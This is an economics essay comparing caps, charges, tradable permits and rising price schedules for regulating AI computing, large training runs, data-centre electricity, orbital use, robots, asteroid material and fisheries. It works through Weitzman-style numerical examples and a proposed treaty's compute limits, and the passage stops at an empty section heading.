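Felipe Calero (2026), in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, favours a cap if harm jumps sharply as use grows, and a tax if harm grows smoothly. He expects jumps from misaligned AI and other catastrophic risks, where the catastrophe either happens or doesn't. He thinks unemployment and wider social harms should grow more smoothly. Since AI may cause both kinds of harm, he would combine a cap with a tax below it.

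Calero also has reasons for a tax that don't depend on how harm rises with use. A tax lets the most valuable work continue and prices out the least valuable, and the government can spend the revenue on reducing risks. The tax becomes less effective at restraining companies as AI becomes worth more to them, but Calero counts this partly as an advantage because it relieves some of the pressure that would build up under a fixed limit.

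A cap controls the dangerous quantity directly. If the aim is to prevent training runs above 10²⁷ operations, a tax set too low may have little effect. Calero also thinks regulators may find caps easier to monitor.

He makes an exception to the claim that a tax preserves the best uses, because the companies willing to pay most may be the most dangerous, for example if the main worry is AI that speeds up its own development.

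Calero gives no slopes and doesn't calculate Δ, and his rule is only a rough substitute for Weitzman's comparison because marginal harm can rise steeply without jumping. In the earlier example, the marginal harm of 30 + 3q had no jump, but the cap was much better because v was only 1. The marginal harm from job loss might rise like this if the first people displaced easily find new work but those displaced later don't.

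A jump in harm may not favour a cap either, if nobody knows where the jump is. Suppose that use above some threshold causes a loss of 4,000, and that the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 100 units. Each extra unit then raises the chance of crossing it by 1 percentage point, which adds 40 to expected harm. Because this addition is the same at every level of use, h is zero. With the original value line, the best charge is 40, the best cap is 30, and the charge is better by 25.

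Now suppose the threshold is most likely to be near 50 units, and steadily less likely to be closer to 0 or 100. Each further unit up to 50 is then more dangerous than the one before. With a loss of 4,000, expected marginal harm is 1.6q, and a charge is still slightly better because 1.6 is less than v, which is 2. With a loss of 10,000, expected marginal harm is 4q, and a cap is better by 25. The case for a cap therefore depends on the size of the loss, whether each further unit is more dangerous than the last, and whether there is a jump.

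Electricity probably combines the two patterns. Prices rise gradually as a utility builds new plants and lines, but a grid can also fail if demand exceeds what it can carry. Engineers can estimate that limit, so a cap is better justified for electricity than for a resource whose threshold is unknown.

### The limits in a proposed treaty

A treaty drafted at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that superhuman AI could cause human extinction, relies almost entirely on fixed limits. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would enforce these rules:

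| Activity | Limit | Rule above the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Any training run | 10²² operations | Approval and monitoring |
| Further training of an existing model | 10²³ operations | Ban |
| Any training run | 10²⁴ operations | Ban |
| Connected AI chips outside monitored facilities | Capacity of 16 Nvidia H100 chips | Ban |

The treaty's limits on cluster size and training compute work together. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. The drafters calculate that a cluster of that size would take about a week to perform 10²² operations, where monitoring begins, and two years to perform 10²⁴, where the ban begins. Someone with an undeclared cluster could therefore reach the monitored range, but reaching the banned range would be impractical. The ban begins somewhat below the roughly 3 × 10²⁴ operations used to train DeepSeek-V3, an advanced Chinese model. The treaty's technical body could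 allow exceptions for work such as self-driving vehicles and medical technology.

Scher and colleagues write that nobody knows what scale of training would produce dangerous abilities. They set their ban at 10²⁴ operations, below the level at which they expect danger. Models trained with about 10²² operations have so far seemed harmless to them. Their harm line therefore stays near zero at small scales and rises enormously at some unknown point above the ban. They also assume that passing that point would be far worse than stopping short of it, and perhaps irreversible.

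If the possible loss is as large as extinction, h would exceed any plausible v as long as danger becomes more likely with each step up in scale. If the danger were equally likely to begin at any scale, expected marginal harm would be constant but immense. Nobody would pay a charge equal to that harm, so the charge would work like a ban. The drafters would then have to justify their preference for a limit on enforcement grounds.

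The treaty also differs from Weitzman's model in that it limits each training run rather than total use, so a hundred runs of 9 × 10²³ operations could all go ahead with approval. That makes sense if harm comes from the most capable model rather than from total computing. Tradable permits for total computing would not prevent that harm, because one company could buy enough of them for a single dangerous run.

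The weakest part is the position of the jump. Calero's example of 10²⁷ operations is a thousand times the treaty's limit, and better algorithms keep changing what a given number of operations can produce. A government that doubts there is any jump between the treaty's limit and 10²⁷ would see little reason to give up the models in between.

### Orbit, an unowned resource with a price

AI companies may soon need a lot of orbital space. *Progress and Bottlenecks in Large-Scale Commercial Space Transportation Systems* lists a SpaceX plan to deploy about 100 gigawatts of data centres in orbit each year, within four to five years. Each satellite adds to the risk of collisions, which destroy satellites and scatter debris. No operator pays for the risk it imposes on others.

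In *Orbital-use fees could more than quadruple the value of the space industry*, Rao, Burgess and Kaffine (2020) fitted a model of launches, profits and debris to historical data. They used it to calculate the yearly fee on satellite operators that would maximize the industry's long-run value. The fee starts at about $14,900 per satellite in 2020 and rises to about $235,000 in 2040. For comparison, the average satellite earned a profit of about $2.1 million in 2015.

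The fee would raise the long-run value of the satellite industry from about $600 billion to about $3 trillion. Removing half the debris every year at no cost would recover at most 9.5 per cent of the value lost without a fee, because cleaner orbits attract more launches. Rao and colleagues describe their projections as correct only to an order of magnitude.

The study makes a strong case for putting a price on orbit, but it doesn't show that a fee is better than permits. Its model leaves out uncertainty about operators' costs and treats fees and tradable permits as equivalent. The study says only that Weitzman's results "should apply". In a chapter for the OECD, Erika Scuderi writes that nobody yet knows whether Weitzman's condition for preferring a tax holds for orbital pollution.

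In an earlier paper, *Economic Principles of Space Traffic Control*, Rao (2018) argued that the slopes don't matter here. Regulators and operators see much the same tracking data and are equally uncertain about collisions, so operators have no private knowledge that a fee could make use of. That holds in his model, where every satellite earns the same known return. But the owner of a computing satellite would know more than a regulator about its customers and costs, so the slopes would matter again.

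Rao's assumptions allow a rough comparison of them. Let S be the number of satellites, F the cost of one, and ℓ(S) the share that collisions destroy in a year. If the return on a satellite is fixed, marginal value falls only because a new satellite risks a collision itself, so v = Fℓ′. The new satellite also costs the other operators FSℓ′, which rises at the rate h = F(ℓ′ + Sℓ″). Dividing gives

h/v = 1 + Sℓ″/ℓ′.

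In the formula Rao uses for simulations, one part of ℓ rises in proportion to the number of satellites, because debris hits them, and another part rises with the square of that number, because satellites hit each other. With debris held constant, the ratio is 1 if debris causes nearly all the collisions, and a fee and permits do equally well. If satellites mostly hit each other, the ratio is 2, and misjudging the return on a satellite does four times as much harm under a fee as under permits.

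A fee can still be better if the return on each satellite falls quickly enough as operators launch more. *OPUS* (2023), a later model of satellites and debris, assumes that returns either fall or stay flat as competing operators add satellites. Orbital economists have calculated a price in some detail, but the choice between a fee and permits depends on how quickly returns fall, which even this model does not settle.

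Orbit also has a threshold. If debris becomes dense enough, collisions create fragments faster than they fall back to Earth, even if all launches stop. This runaway growth is called Kessler syndrome. Rao and colleagues say that their model probably understates the benefits of a fee because it leaves this out. Rao and Rondina, in *The Economics of Orbit Use* (2022), find that operators launch too many satellites whether or not runaway debris is possible. A fee can address that overuse, but the risk of Kessler syndrome gives regulators a reason to limit the total number of satellites as well.

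The effect of a charge also depends on what the regulator charges for. Rao finds that a charge on launches protects companies already in orbit from competition and encourages a rush of launches before it begins. A yearly charge on each satellite in orbit avoids both problems. *Orbital Debris in Earth Orbit* (2026) proposes that the fee also depend on how much danger each object adds, judged by features such as its mass, altitude and how reliably its owner will dispose of it.

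### Robots and asteroid material

The slopes for robots have to be estimated by reasoning. The value of another robot should fall quickly while factories, repair crews and suitable jobs are scarce. Once robots can do most jobs and help build more robots, the value of another one may hardly fall at all. How the harm grows depends on what the robots do. Harm from job loss might grow gradually, while harm from a robot force would jump once the force was large enough to overpower a state. A charge looks reasonable for early commercial use, but its effects would become harder to predict as production expanded.

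Asteroid material is harder still to judge, because both slopes may be close to zero. An automated industry could use the ten-thousandth tonne about as well as the first, and there is so much material that each tonne taken may leave later claimants little worse off. A small change in h can then reverse the sign of Δ. With v = 0.1 and σ² = 100, Δ is +250 if h is 0.05 and −250 if h is 0.15. Nobody could measure h that precisely before mining begins. A cap would at least limit how much the first miners could take. It makes most sense if the main danger is that an early lead becomes permanent, since that harm could rise steeply with the share that one party takes.

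The table summarises the likely slopes. If measured slopes differed from these, the instrument could change in every row except the one for fixed capacity.

| Resource | Likely slope of marginal value | Likely slope of marginal harm | Quality of evidence | Instrument indicated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing for everyday use of models | Fairly steep at first, flatter over years | Gentle if job loss grows gradually | Early estimates of value; argument about harm | Charge, with less confidence over longer periods |
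| Computing capacity that is fixed for some months | Nearly vertical | Makes little difference | Follows from the formula | Either |
| Largest training runs | Uncertain; depends on what extra ability is worth | Very steep if a catastrophic threshold is near | Indirect for value; argument for harm | Cap on each run, if the threshold is plausible |
| Electricity for data centres | Similar to computing | Gentle at first, steep near the grid's limit | Grid limits are measurable | Charge, with a cap near the limit |
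| Robots | Steep at first, perhaps nearly flat later | Gentle for job loss, steep for military force | Reasoning only | Charge early, cap if value becomes flat |
| Low Earth orbit | Depends on how fast returns fall | At least as steep as value if returns are fixed | Calibrated models, but no settled comparison of slopes | Permits or a fee; a cap near runaway debris |
| Asteroid material | Perhaps nearly flat | Unknown | Reasoning only | Cap, provisionally |

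## Testing each instrument against large errors

The choice between a cap and a charge depends on slopes that are mostly guesses, and even for tokens the estimates vary widely. A rule-maker therefore needs to know how large the losses from each instrument would be if the estimates were badly wrong. A rule *fails gracefully* if those losses stay small and people can later reverse them.

### Four measures of failure

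*Expected loss*, the measure behind Δ, weights the loss in each possible case by its probability. For AI, those probabilities mostly don't exist. A *worst-case* comparison needs only a list of possible cases. The rule-maker finds the lowest net benefit each rule could produce and picks the rule for which that figure is highest.

*Regret* is how much worse a rule does than the best that anyone could have done in the same case. A cap of 30 has a regret of 16.7 when marginal value is 110 − 2q. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) assembles 100 climate-economy models from published work, derives candidate policies from them, and ranks the policies by their greatest regret. The worst-case measure can depend entirely on a case that turns out badly under every rule, but such a case adds no regret because no rule could have helped.

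Both measures depend on which cases are on the list. *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (2026) makes this criticism of earlier work on climate policy, which looked for the policy with the smallest maximum regret across six climate models. There is no reason to think any of the six is correct.

Errors also differ in how reversible they are. If a cap on mining is too tight, a later government can raise it and the asteroid will still be there, whereas debris from an overcrowded orbit may stay up for decades. Underuse can also do permanent damage, for example if a patient dies while a treatment is delayed.

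### When valuable uses are also harmful

Uncertainty about harm drops out of Δ only if it is unrelated to uncertainty about value. Suppose that marginal value turns out e higher than expected and marginal harm f higher. Under a charge, use rises by e/v, and each of those extra units does f more harm than the rule-maker allowed for. This adds ef/v to the harm. The average of ef is the covariance of the two errors, so

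Δ = σ²(v − h)/(2v²) − cov/v.

Weitzman gives the same correction in a footnote. In the original example, if an error of ten in value always comes with an error of five in harm in the same direction, the covariance is 50.

| True marginal value | True marginal harm | Best amount | Use under the cap | Use under the charge | Loss under the cap | Loss under the charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 110 − 2q | 15 + q | 31.7 | 30 | 35 | 4.2 | 16.7 |
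| 90 − 2q | 5 + q | 28.3 | 30 | 25 | 4.2 | 16.7 |

The extra term is −50/2 = −25, which turns Δ from 12.5 to −12.5. The slopes haven't changed, but the cap is now better.

Less than this is enough to cancel the charge's advantage. Δ reaches zero when the unexpected harm averages ½(1 − h/v) of the unexpected value, which is a quarter in this example. If it averages more than half of the unexpected value, a cap is better whatever the slopes, even when marginal harm is flat.

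Stavins (1996), in *Correlated Uncertainty and Policy Instrument Choice*, observed that for two decades environmental economists had generally treated uncertainty about benefits as irrelevant to the choice between capping and charging. Berreby, Wang and Wang (2021), in *Prices versus Quantities Revisited*, modelled lasting shocks to the cost of cutting carbon emissions, which shift the cost and damage curves together. They found that these joint shifts affect the ranking of the two instruments as much as the ratio of the curves' slopes does.

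For AI, the sign of the covariance depends on why the value differed from what was expected. A model that is worth more because it can carry out long projects unsupervised can probably also do more damage in the wrong hands, and one that is worth more because it replaces more workers displaces more people. Both examples suggest a positive covariance, as does Calero's worry that the highest bidders may be the most dangerous. But the covariance could be negative if the extra value comes from reliability, since a model that makes fewer mistakes may also be safer. With a covariance of −50, the charge's advantage would triple to 37.5.

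For electricity, the covariance is probably closer to zero, since the value of AI services has little to do with the condition of the grid. Hot days are an exception, because data centres and households both need more cooling then. Nobody appears to have measured any of these covariances. A positive covariance seems most plausible for the most capable models, where the possibility of catastrophe already favours a cap. For everyday computing, a covariance above 25 would make a cap better than a charge in the original example.

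Kang considers a similar problem with many users. The regulator knows how much each kind of user wants and the average harm per unit, but not which users cause the harm. Suppose 99 users take 10 units each, one takes 100, and the harm per unit, averaged over the 100 users, is 10. If every user is equally harmful, total harm is 10,900. If the heaviest user causes all the harm, that user's harm per unit is 1,000 and the total is 100,000. A cap of 20 units per user reduces this worst case to 20,000.

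Kang proves that such a ceiling gives the best worst-case result when the regulator doesn't know who does the harm, or knows that heavy users tend to do more per unit. If heavy users tend to do less, the best rule is a uniform tax equal to the average harm. In a supplement, Kang extends the reasoning to Weitzman's own problem and again finds that a quantity control is best, even when the regulator can choose any schedule of payments. So under this criterion, a charge still does worse than a quantity control even if its rate rises with use, as Kaplow and Shavell propose. However, the ceiling has to apply to each user and can't be tradable, like the treaty's limit on each training run.

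### Fish that nobody has counted

In fisheries, a negative covariance can make a charge the safer rule. *Landing Fees vs Harvest Quotas with Uncertain Fish Stocks* (Weitzman, 2002) compares a fee per fish landed with a quota on the total catch when regulators must set one or the other before they know how many young fish have joined the stock. It finds that the fee does better, contrary to the conventional wisdom in fisheries. *Prices versus Quantities in Fisheries Models* (Jensen and Vestergaard, 2003) explains that a fee can let a desired quantity of fish escape capture, which a quota does not guarantee.

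In an invented example, fish sell for 100 a tonne. Catching a tonne costs 3,000/S, where S is the stock left in the sea in thousands of tonnes, because boats must search longer as fish become scarce. The regulators want to leave 50,000 tonnes. A fee of 40 a tonne leaves boats with 60 a tonne, so they stop fishing when catching a tonne costs 60, which happens at S = 50. If the regulators expect a stock of 80,000 tonnes, they could instead set a quota of 30,000 tonnes.

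| Stock at the start of the season | Left under a quota of 30 | Left under a fee of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 30 | 50 |
| 80 | 50 | 50 |
| 100 | 70 | 50 |

When fish are scarce, each one costs more to catch, so it is worth less to the fisher. Catching it also does more harm to the future stock. The errors in value and harm therefore have opposite signs. Gylfason and Weitzman used this argument against Iceland's fishery quota system, in place since 1984, and extended it to all open-seas fishing.

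Other economists have found limits to this result. *Landing fees versus fish quotas* (2003) confirms it in simulations for uncertain stocks, but finds that quotas can do better when the price or availability of fish is uncertain. In the example, if the market price rose to 140 and the fee stayed at 40, boats would keep fishing until the stock fell to 30. Hansen and Jensen conclude in *Regulating fisheries under uncertainty* (2017) that quotas are always better when the main uncertainty is about the fishery's economic structure, the kind they think most regulators face.

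The advantage of a fee also depends on the species. Cod spread out, so they become harder to find as their numbers fall, but herring gather in shoals, so they stay easy to find. If catching a tonne always cost 50, a fee of 40 would leave a profit of 10 on every tonne, however few fish remained. Jensen and Vestergaard find that Weitzman's original test of slopes applies to fisheries like herring but may fail for those like cod. They also report a count that found about 55 fisheries managed with individual quotas and none with taxes.

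Some of the resources AI uses may be like cod, which cost more to catch as the stock shrinks. Groundwater for cooling costs more to pump as the water table falls, and the company running the pumps notices first. If miners take the most accessible asteroid material first and nobody knows how much there is, a charge would stop them sooner where the material is scarce, while a cap in tonnes might let them take all of it. The cost of running a chip, by contrast, does not rise when earlier computing has done harm.

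### When the slopes are unknown

In another footnote, Weitzman lets the slopes themselves be uncertain. Under a charge, an error of one in marginal value changes use by 1/v units. Suppose the rule-maker knows only the average of this response, and let δ be its standard deviation as a fraction of that average. If the response is unrelated to the error in value, then

Δ = σ²/(2v) − hσ²(1 + δ²)/(2v²).

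Doubling the response doubles the gain from flexibility but quadruples the extra harm, so uncertainty about the response weakens the case for the charge. In the original example the average response is half a unit. If the response is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.8, δ is 0.6 and the charge's advantage, Δ, falls from 12.5 to 8. At δ = 1, Δ is zero. Uncertainty about h does not change Δ if it is unrelated to the other errors, because only the average h matters.

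Under Weitzman's formula, a very flat value line or a very steep harm line is enough to make a charge disastrous. The loss from wrongly choosing a cap grows without limit only if both lines flatten together while the value line stays steeper. Weitzman calls those circumstances "thin", and expects planners who are unsure of both slopes to prefer caps as "better for avoiding very bad planning mistakes". Asteroid material may be one of these thin cases, since both of its lines could be nearly flat, so a cap on it could also cause a very large loss.

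Hill doesn't use single probabilities where the evidence doesn't support them. He judges each rule by the highest expected total cost that the evidence allows, where total cost is the value users forgo plus the harm they do. When the evidence only sets bounds on costs and slopes, the best cap never does worse than the best charge. The cap does strictly better if the evidence shows only that the slope of marginal cost is positive.

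A charge can cut use much too far. Suppose that each of the first 30 units is worth 39, just below the charge of 40, so users take none. The best amount would be 29 units, where marginal harm is also 39. The charge therefore loses about 420, compared with 0.5 for the cap of 30.

Hill's more general formula separates errors with known probabilities from errors without them. In simplified form and in the notation for resource use, a charge costs more than a cap by at least

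(s²/2)(h − v) + (ε²/2)[h − v·v₀/(v − v₀)].

Here s² is the variance in use from causes the rule-maker can assign probabilities to, and ε is how far average use could differ from the target because of causes it can't. The slope of the highest credible value line is v, and v₀ is the flattest slope the evidence allows. The first term is Weitzman's and equals −12.5 in the original example. If v₀ is 0.2, the second term outweighs it once ε exceeds about 5.7 units.

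One lead author of the relevant climate report told Hill that there were no established results on how steeply the marginal cost of cutting emissions rises.

Hill's result supports strict caps less than it may seem to, because his best cap is the one that suits the *highest* credible value of use. In the original example, if a unit might be worth ten times the estimate, that cap is about 47 units instead of 30. Someone whose main fear is harm to other people would want a lower cap.

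### Errors by a factor of ten

Weitzman's formula assumes small errors. Here the rule-maker misjudges value by a factor of ten, while harm stays at 10 + q, the cap at 30 and the charge at 40. Ten times the value can mean that each use is worth ten times as much, or that there are ten times as many uses of the same worth.

| What is true | Marginal value | Best amount | Use under the cap | Use under the charge | Loss under the cap | Loss under the charge |
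|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each use is worth a tenth as much | 10 − 0.2q | 0 | 30 | 0 | 540 | 0 |
| Each use is worth ten times as much | 1,000 − 20q | 47.1 | 30 | 48 | 3,086 | 8 |
| There are a tenth as many uses | 100 − 20q | 4.3 | 5 | 3 | 5 | 17 |
| There are ten times as many uses | 100 − 0.2q | 75 | 30 | 300 | 1,215 | 30,375 |

The first two rows strongly favor a charge. When the resource is nearly worthless, users under the cap still take 30 units, because each unit is worth a little to them and the harm falls on others. The charge stops this use. When each unit is worth far more than expected, the cap prevents most of the possible benefit, while the charge lets users take almost exactly the right amount.

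The charge does so well in the second row because users want no more than 50 units at any price. The fourth row removes that limit. Users then take 300 units under the charge, and the harm exceeds the value to them by 27,000. This error looks more realistic for computing, because new uses and new customers must account for much of the growth in OpenRouter's traffic.

Neither a cap nor a charge helps if the rule-maker has underestimated harm. If value is as expected but marginal harm is ten times the estimate, a ban would be best, but use stays at 30 under both rules and each results in a loss of 5,400.

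### Charges that stop all use

A charge can end use, as in the first row. *The Weitzman price corner* (2015) points out that the standard comparison omits such all-or-nothing responses, in which an industry facing a pollution tax cleans up completely or not at all. When costs are very uncertain, these responses give a tax an extra advantage, which can reverse a recommendation for a quantity limit.

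The advantage arises because use cannot fall below zero or rise above what users can take. In the steep-harm example, marginal value is 150 − q, marginal harm is 30 + 3q, the cap is 30 and the charge is 120. Suppose the error in value is 80 in either direction and users own only enough equipment for 60 units.

| True marginal value | Best amount | Use under the charge, by the formula | Actual use under the charge | Loss under the cap | Loss under the charge |
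|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 230 − q | 50 | 110 | 60 | 800 | 200 |
| 70 − q | 10 | −50 | 0 | 800 | 200 |

By the formula, the charge would lose 7,200 in each case and the cap would be much better. When the limits on use are included, the charge loses only 200 and is 600 better than the cap.

For AI, the upper limit is temporary, because high profits will encourage companies to build more data centres. Once they can supply 110 units, the charge again loses 7,200 in the high-value case, and its average loss of 3,700 is far above the cap's 800. The lower limit of zero use remains, which protects a charge against unwanted use when a resource turns out to be worth little, but a charge set slightly too high can also end a useful activity. The rule-maker would then struggle to tell how much too high the charge was, because use is zero whether a unit is worth 39 or nothing.

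### A threshold in the wrong place

If each unit in the original example is worth ten times as much as expected, and passing 35 units causes an additional loss of 10,000, the best choice is to stop at 35. Continuing to 47 would add only about 1,550 of net benefit before that loss. Compared with stopping at 35, the cap of 30 now loses about 1,538. The charge of 40 loses about 8,460, because users take 48 units and cross the threshold.

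The four measures no longer agree. The table compares the two rules when each unit is worth a tenth of the estimate, exactly the estimate, or ten times the estimate.

| Measure | Cap of 30 | Charge of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss, if the cases are equally likely | 693 | 2,820 |
| Lowest net benefit | −540 | 0 |
| Greatest regret | 1,538 | 8,460 |
| Greatest harm to others | 750 | 11,632 |

A rule-maker who compares only the lowest net benefit under each instrument would choose the charge, even though it allows the catastrophe. Users gain so much in the high-value case that the net benefit stays positive after subtracting the 10,000. That reasoning makes sense only if users' gains can make up for the damage, and they could not make up for human extinction. The charge has the lower expected loss only if the low-value case is at least 13 times as likely as the high-value case. Combining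 the charge with a limit of 30 would avoid the cap's loss of 540 in the low-value case and keep the cap's protection in the high-value case.

The cap's loss of 1,538 is value that users go without, and a later rule-maker can stop most of it by raising the limit, whereas the extra 10,000 may be permanent.

Weitzman expected sharp bends in the benefit line to favour quantities. His examples include the pollution level that makes a river just unfit for swimming and the level of defence that just neutralises an opponent's offence. He wrote that it isn't worthwhile to "fool around" with prices in such situations. In a textbook chapter, Sterner adds that the exact tax would be hard to estimate if harm is insignificant up to a threshold and then rises steeply.

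Pizer (2003), in *Climate Change Catastrophes*, tested this expectation in a model of climate policy and found that it held less strongly than economists had feared. When damages were catastrophic, avoiding the catastrophe mattered much more than doing so efficiently. Taxes and permits both did far better than leaving emissions alone, and the gap between them was never more than 10 per cent.

The same is partly true here. A rule-maker who knew about the threshold at 35 could raise the charge to 300, which would hold use at 35 in the high-value case. But if the original estimate were right, that charge would stop all use and cause a loss of 1,350. A cap of 33 is still better, with a greatest regret of about 650 across the three cases, though its advantage is much smaller than when the charge was 40. Pizer's reassurance is harder to apply to AI, where the range of possible values may be so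 wide that a charge high enough to be safe in one case amounts to a ban in another.

A cap protects people only if it is below the threshold. If the threshold is 28 units, a cap of 30 lets users cross it in all three cases.

| Each unit is worth | Loss under the cap of 30 | Loss under the charge of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| A tenth of the estimate | 10,540 | 0 |
| The estimate | 9,994 | 9,994 |
| Ten times the estimate | 9,238 | 6,160 |

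The charge now does at least as well as the cap in every case. When the resource is nearly worthless, nobody pays for enough of it to reach the threshold. When it is very valuable, users cross the threshold under both rules, but the charge lets them get more benefit from the resource once the damage is done. A comparison by greatest regret would therefore favour the cap if the list of cases put the threshold at 35, and the charge if it put the threshold at 28.

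The rule-maker can allow a margin for this by setting a lower cap. A cap of 20 is below both thresholds, and it costs only 150 if the original estimates are right and there is no threshold. A charge of 60 would also hold use at 20 if the estimates were right, but if each unit were worth ten times as much, users would still take 47.

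## Combining a cap with a charge

A cap of 30 and a charge of 40 can each be written as a list of prices, one per unit. Under the cap, the first 30 units are free and the next costs more than anyone would pay. Under the charge, every unit costs 40. In the original example, marginal harm starts at 10, reaches 40 at the thirtieth unit and keeps rising. A rule with more than one number can match it more closely than either the cap or the charge.

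### Permits with a penalty and a subsidy

In 1976 the economists Marc Roberts and Michael Spence proposed that a regulator issue a fixed number of tradable pollution permits, charge a penalty for each unit emitted without a permit, and pay a smaller subsidy for each permit left unused. *Simple Pricing Schemes for Pollution Control under Asymmetric Information* (Kennedy, Laplante and Whittington, 2010) quotes their argument that each instrument "can protect against the failings of the other". The permits guard against very heavy pollution, and the subsidy gives firms a reason to cut further when cutting turns out to be cheap.

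In the original example, marginal value is equally likely to be 110 − 2q or 90 − 2q. Suppose the regulator issues 30 permits, with a penalty of 43.3 per extra unit and a subsidy of 36.7 per unused permit. If value is high, the user pays the penalty to increase use to 33.3 units, where another unit is worth only 43.3. If value is low, the user gives up permits for the subsidy and reduces use to 26.7 units, where another unit is worth 36.7. These are the best amounts for the two cases, so the rule causes no loss in either.

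The fit is exact because the regulator chose the numbers for those two errors. With the same numbers, other errors still cause losses:

| True marginal value | Loss under the cap of 30 | Loss under the charge of 40 | Loss under permits with penalty and subsidy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 105 − 2q | 4.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 110 − 2q | 16.7 | 4.2 | 0 |
| 120 − 2q | 66.7 | 16.7 | 4.2 |

If the regulator chooses the numbers well, this rule can't do worse on average than a cap or a charge, because both are special cases of it. The rule becomes a plain charge when the penalty and the subsidy are both 40, and a plain cap when the penalty is prohibitive and there is no subsidy.

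Choosing these numbers well is the hard part. Kennedy and colleagues point out that the permit price can settle at the subsidy, at the penalty or somewhere between. To find the best numbers, the regulator has to know how companies' actual costs are distributed in each case, but it can't observe those costs.

### A charge that follows the harm line

Roberts and Spence also described a version with many kinds of permit. With enough kinds, the steps in price follow the marginal harm line. Kaplow and Shavell start from that line, so in the original example they would charge 10 + q for the next unit after q units have been used. The price would be 20 after ten units, 40 after 30 and 60 after 50. The user stops when the value of another unit equals the harm it does, wherever the value line turns out to be.

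The regulator needs to know only the harm line to set this charge. To find the best cap or the best flat charge, it must also know the likely positions of the value line. The difference shows up when the rule-maker misjudges value by a factor of ten, as in the earlier test:

| What is true | Use under the rising charge | Loss under the rising charge | Loss under the cap of 30 | Loss under the flat charge of 40 |
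|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each use is worth a tenth as much | 0 | 0 | 540 | 0 |
| Each use is worth ten times as much | 47.1 | 0 | 3,086 | 8 |
| There are a tenth as many uses | 4.3 | 0 | 5 | 17 |
| There are ten times as many uses | 75 | 0 | 1,215 | 30,375 |

The flat charge fails badly in the last row because the three-hundredth unit costs the same as the first. The rising charge avoids this problem, but it depends entirely on the estimate of harm. If marginal harm is really ten times the estimate, the rising charge does no better than the cap or the flat charge.

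Kaplow and Shavell propose charging firms for the *expected* harm when the actual harm is uncertain. They compare this with the choice of a benevolent dictator who knows the firm's costs but not the harm, and who would therefore minimise the cost of control plus expected harm. A firm that pays expected harm as a tax minimises the same sum, so it makes the same choice, and no cap can do better on average.

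Kaplow and Shavell's argument applies to average losses, so Kang's result that a quantity control is best, even compared with a rising charge, still holds for someone who cares only about the worst case. Kaplow and Shavell also leave out administrative costs and politics, and their proof covers a single firm whose costs are unrelated to the harm.

### When value and harm rise together

Kaplow and Shavell think costs and harm are usually unrelated, since how a pollutant affects the body has little to do with how much it costs to filter. Their view is less convincing for the most capable AI models, whose value and danger may well rise together.

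In the earlier example, an error of ten in value came with an error of five in harm in the same direction, so the best amounts were 31.7 and 28.3 units. A charge of 10 + q leads to 33.3 and 26.7 units and loses 4.2 in each case, the same as the cap. If the unexpected harm averages more than half of the unexpected value, the cap beats this charge whatever the slopes are.

Kaplow and Shavell accept that the schedule would have to change, and say that the corrected version would again be better than a cap. Weitzman, in *Optimal Rewards for Economic Regulation* (1978), had already worked out the correction for straight lines. He looked for the best payment schedule of any shape and found that it combines a price with a penalty for missing a target. For the original example, a user who takes q units would pay

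40q + (w/2)(q − 30)²,

give or take a fixed sum. The next unit then costs 40 + w(q − 30). If w is zero, this is a flat charge, and if w is enormous, it is a cap. With one user and unrelated errors, the best w equals h, the slope of marginal harm. Here h is 1, so the next unit costs 10 + q, just as Kaplow and Shavell propose.

Now let r be the unexpected harm that comes, on average, with each unit of unexpected value. In the notation for resource use, Weitzman's formula becomes

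w = (h + rv)/(1 − r).

In the example, r is ½, so w is 4. The next unit costs 40 + 4(q − 30), and the user takes 31.7 units when value is high and 28.3 when it is low, which eliminates the loss.

As r approaches 1, w grows without limit, and a cap becomes the best rule of any shape. If r is above 1, the user should take less when the resource is worth more. Weitzman notes that no payment schedule can make a firm do this, so a cap is still the best available rule. A cap on the most capable models is therefore justified if each extra dollar of value tends to bring at least a dollar of extra harm, even without a jump in harm.

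### Several companies, one harm line

Marginal harm depends on total use, which no company knows when it decides how much to use. Kaplow and Shavell would bill companies at the end of each period, at a rate equal to the marginal harm at the companies' total use. They expect companies to learn to predict that rate, much as companies already predict next week's prices for their supplies.

Weitzman rejects bills that depend on other firms' choices, because firms might find them "arbitrary or capricious" and might refuse to bear the risk. He instead gives each firm its own target and schedule. If n similar users have errors in value with correlation ρ, and harm is unrelated to value, the best slope w for each user's charge is h[1 + (n − 1)ρ], where h is the slope of marginal harm. With ten companies whose values always move together, each company's charge has to rise ten times as steeply as marginal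 harm, because when one expands, the other nine expand too.

A regulator could also give every company the same rising schedule, as many water and electricity utilities do. Kennedy and colleagues favour this for its simplicity, but it makes large users pay more than small ones for their last unit. Suppose a large company has a marginal value of 100 − 2.5q and a small one 100 − 10q. Together they respond to a single price as the original user did. If each pays 10 + 2q for its next unit, the large company stops at 20 units, where another is worth 50, and the small one stops at 7.5, where another is worth 25. Moving a unit from the small company to the large one would create value without adding harm. The large company could also split in two so that each half starts at the bottom of the schedule, which would raise its total use from 20 units to about 26.

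Kennedy and colleagues compared three rules in a simulation with two polluters and 30,000 random draws of their costs. The table shows how much the total cost, including harm, exceeded the lowest possible total.

| Rule | Average excess | Greatest excess |
|---|---|---|
| Flat tax | 0.7% | 12.2% |
| Same rising charge for both polluters | 0.3% | 2.7% |
| Roberts and Spence's permits | 0.2% | 5.0% |

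With trading, permits have the lowest average excess, but the rising charge has the lowest maximum. The excesses look small because the polluters were alike in expectation and the regulator knew both slopes. Even so, the polluters' own control costs were sometimes far above the efficient level, by up to 296 per cent under the flat tax and 115 per cent under the rising charge.

Numbered permits would combine trading with a rising charge. In a scheme that Kaplow and Shavell describe, the fee for using each permit equals the marginal harm of the unit with the same number, and companies trade the permits among themselves. If the companies' combined marginal value is 110 − 2q, they use 33.3 permits. The last one carries a fee of 43.3 and sells for nothing, while permit number 10 carries a fee of 20 and sells for 23.3. Every unit therefore costs its user 43.3 in all, and companies use the amount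 at which marginal value equals marginal harm.

### A limit that gives way and a limit that holds

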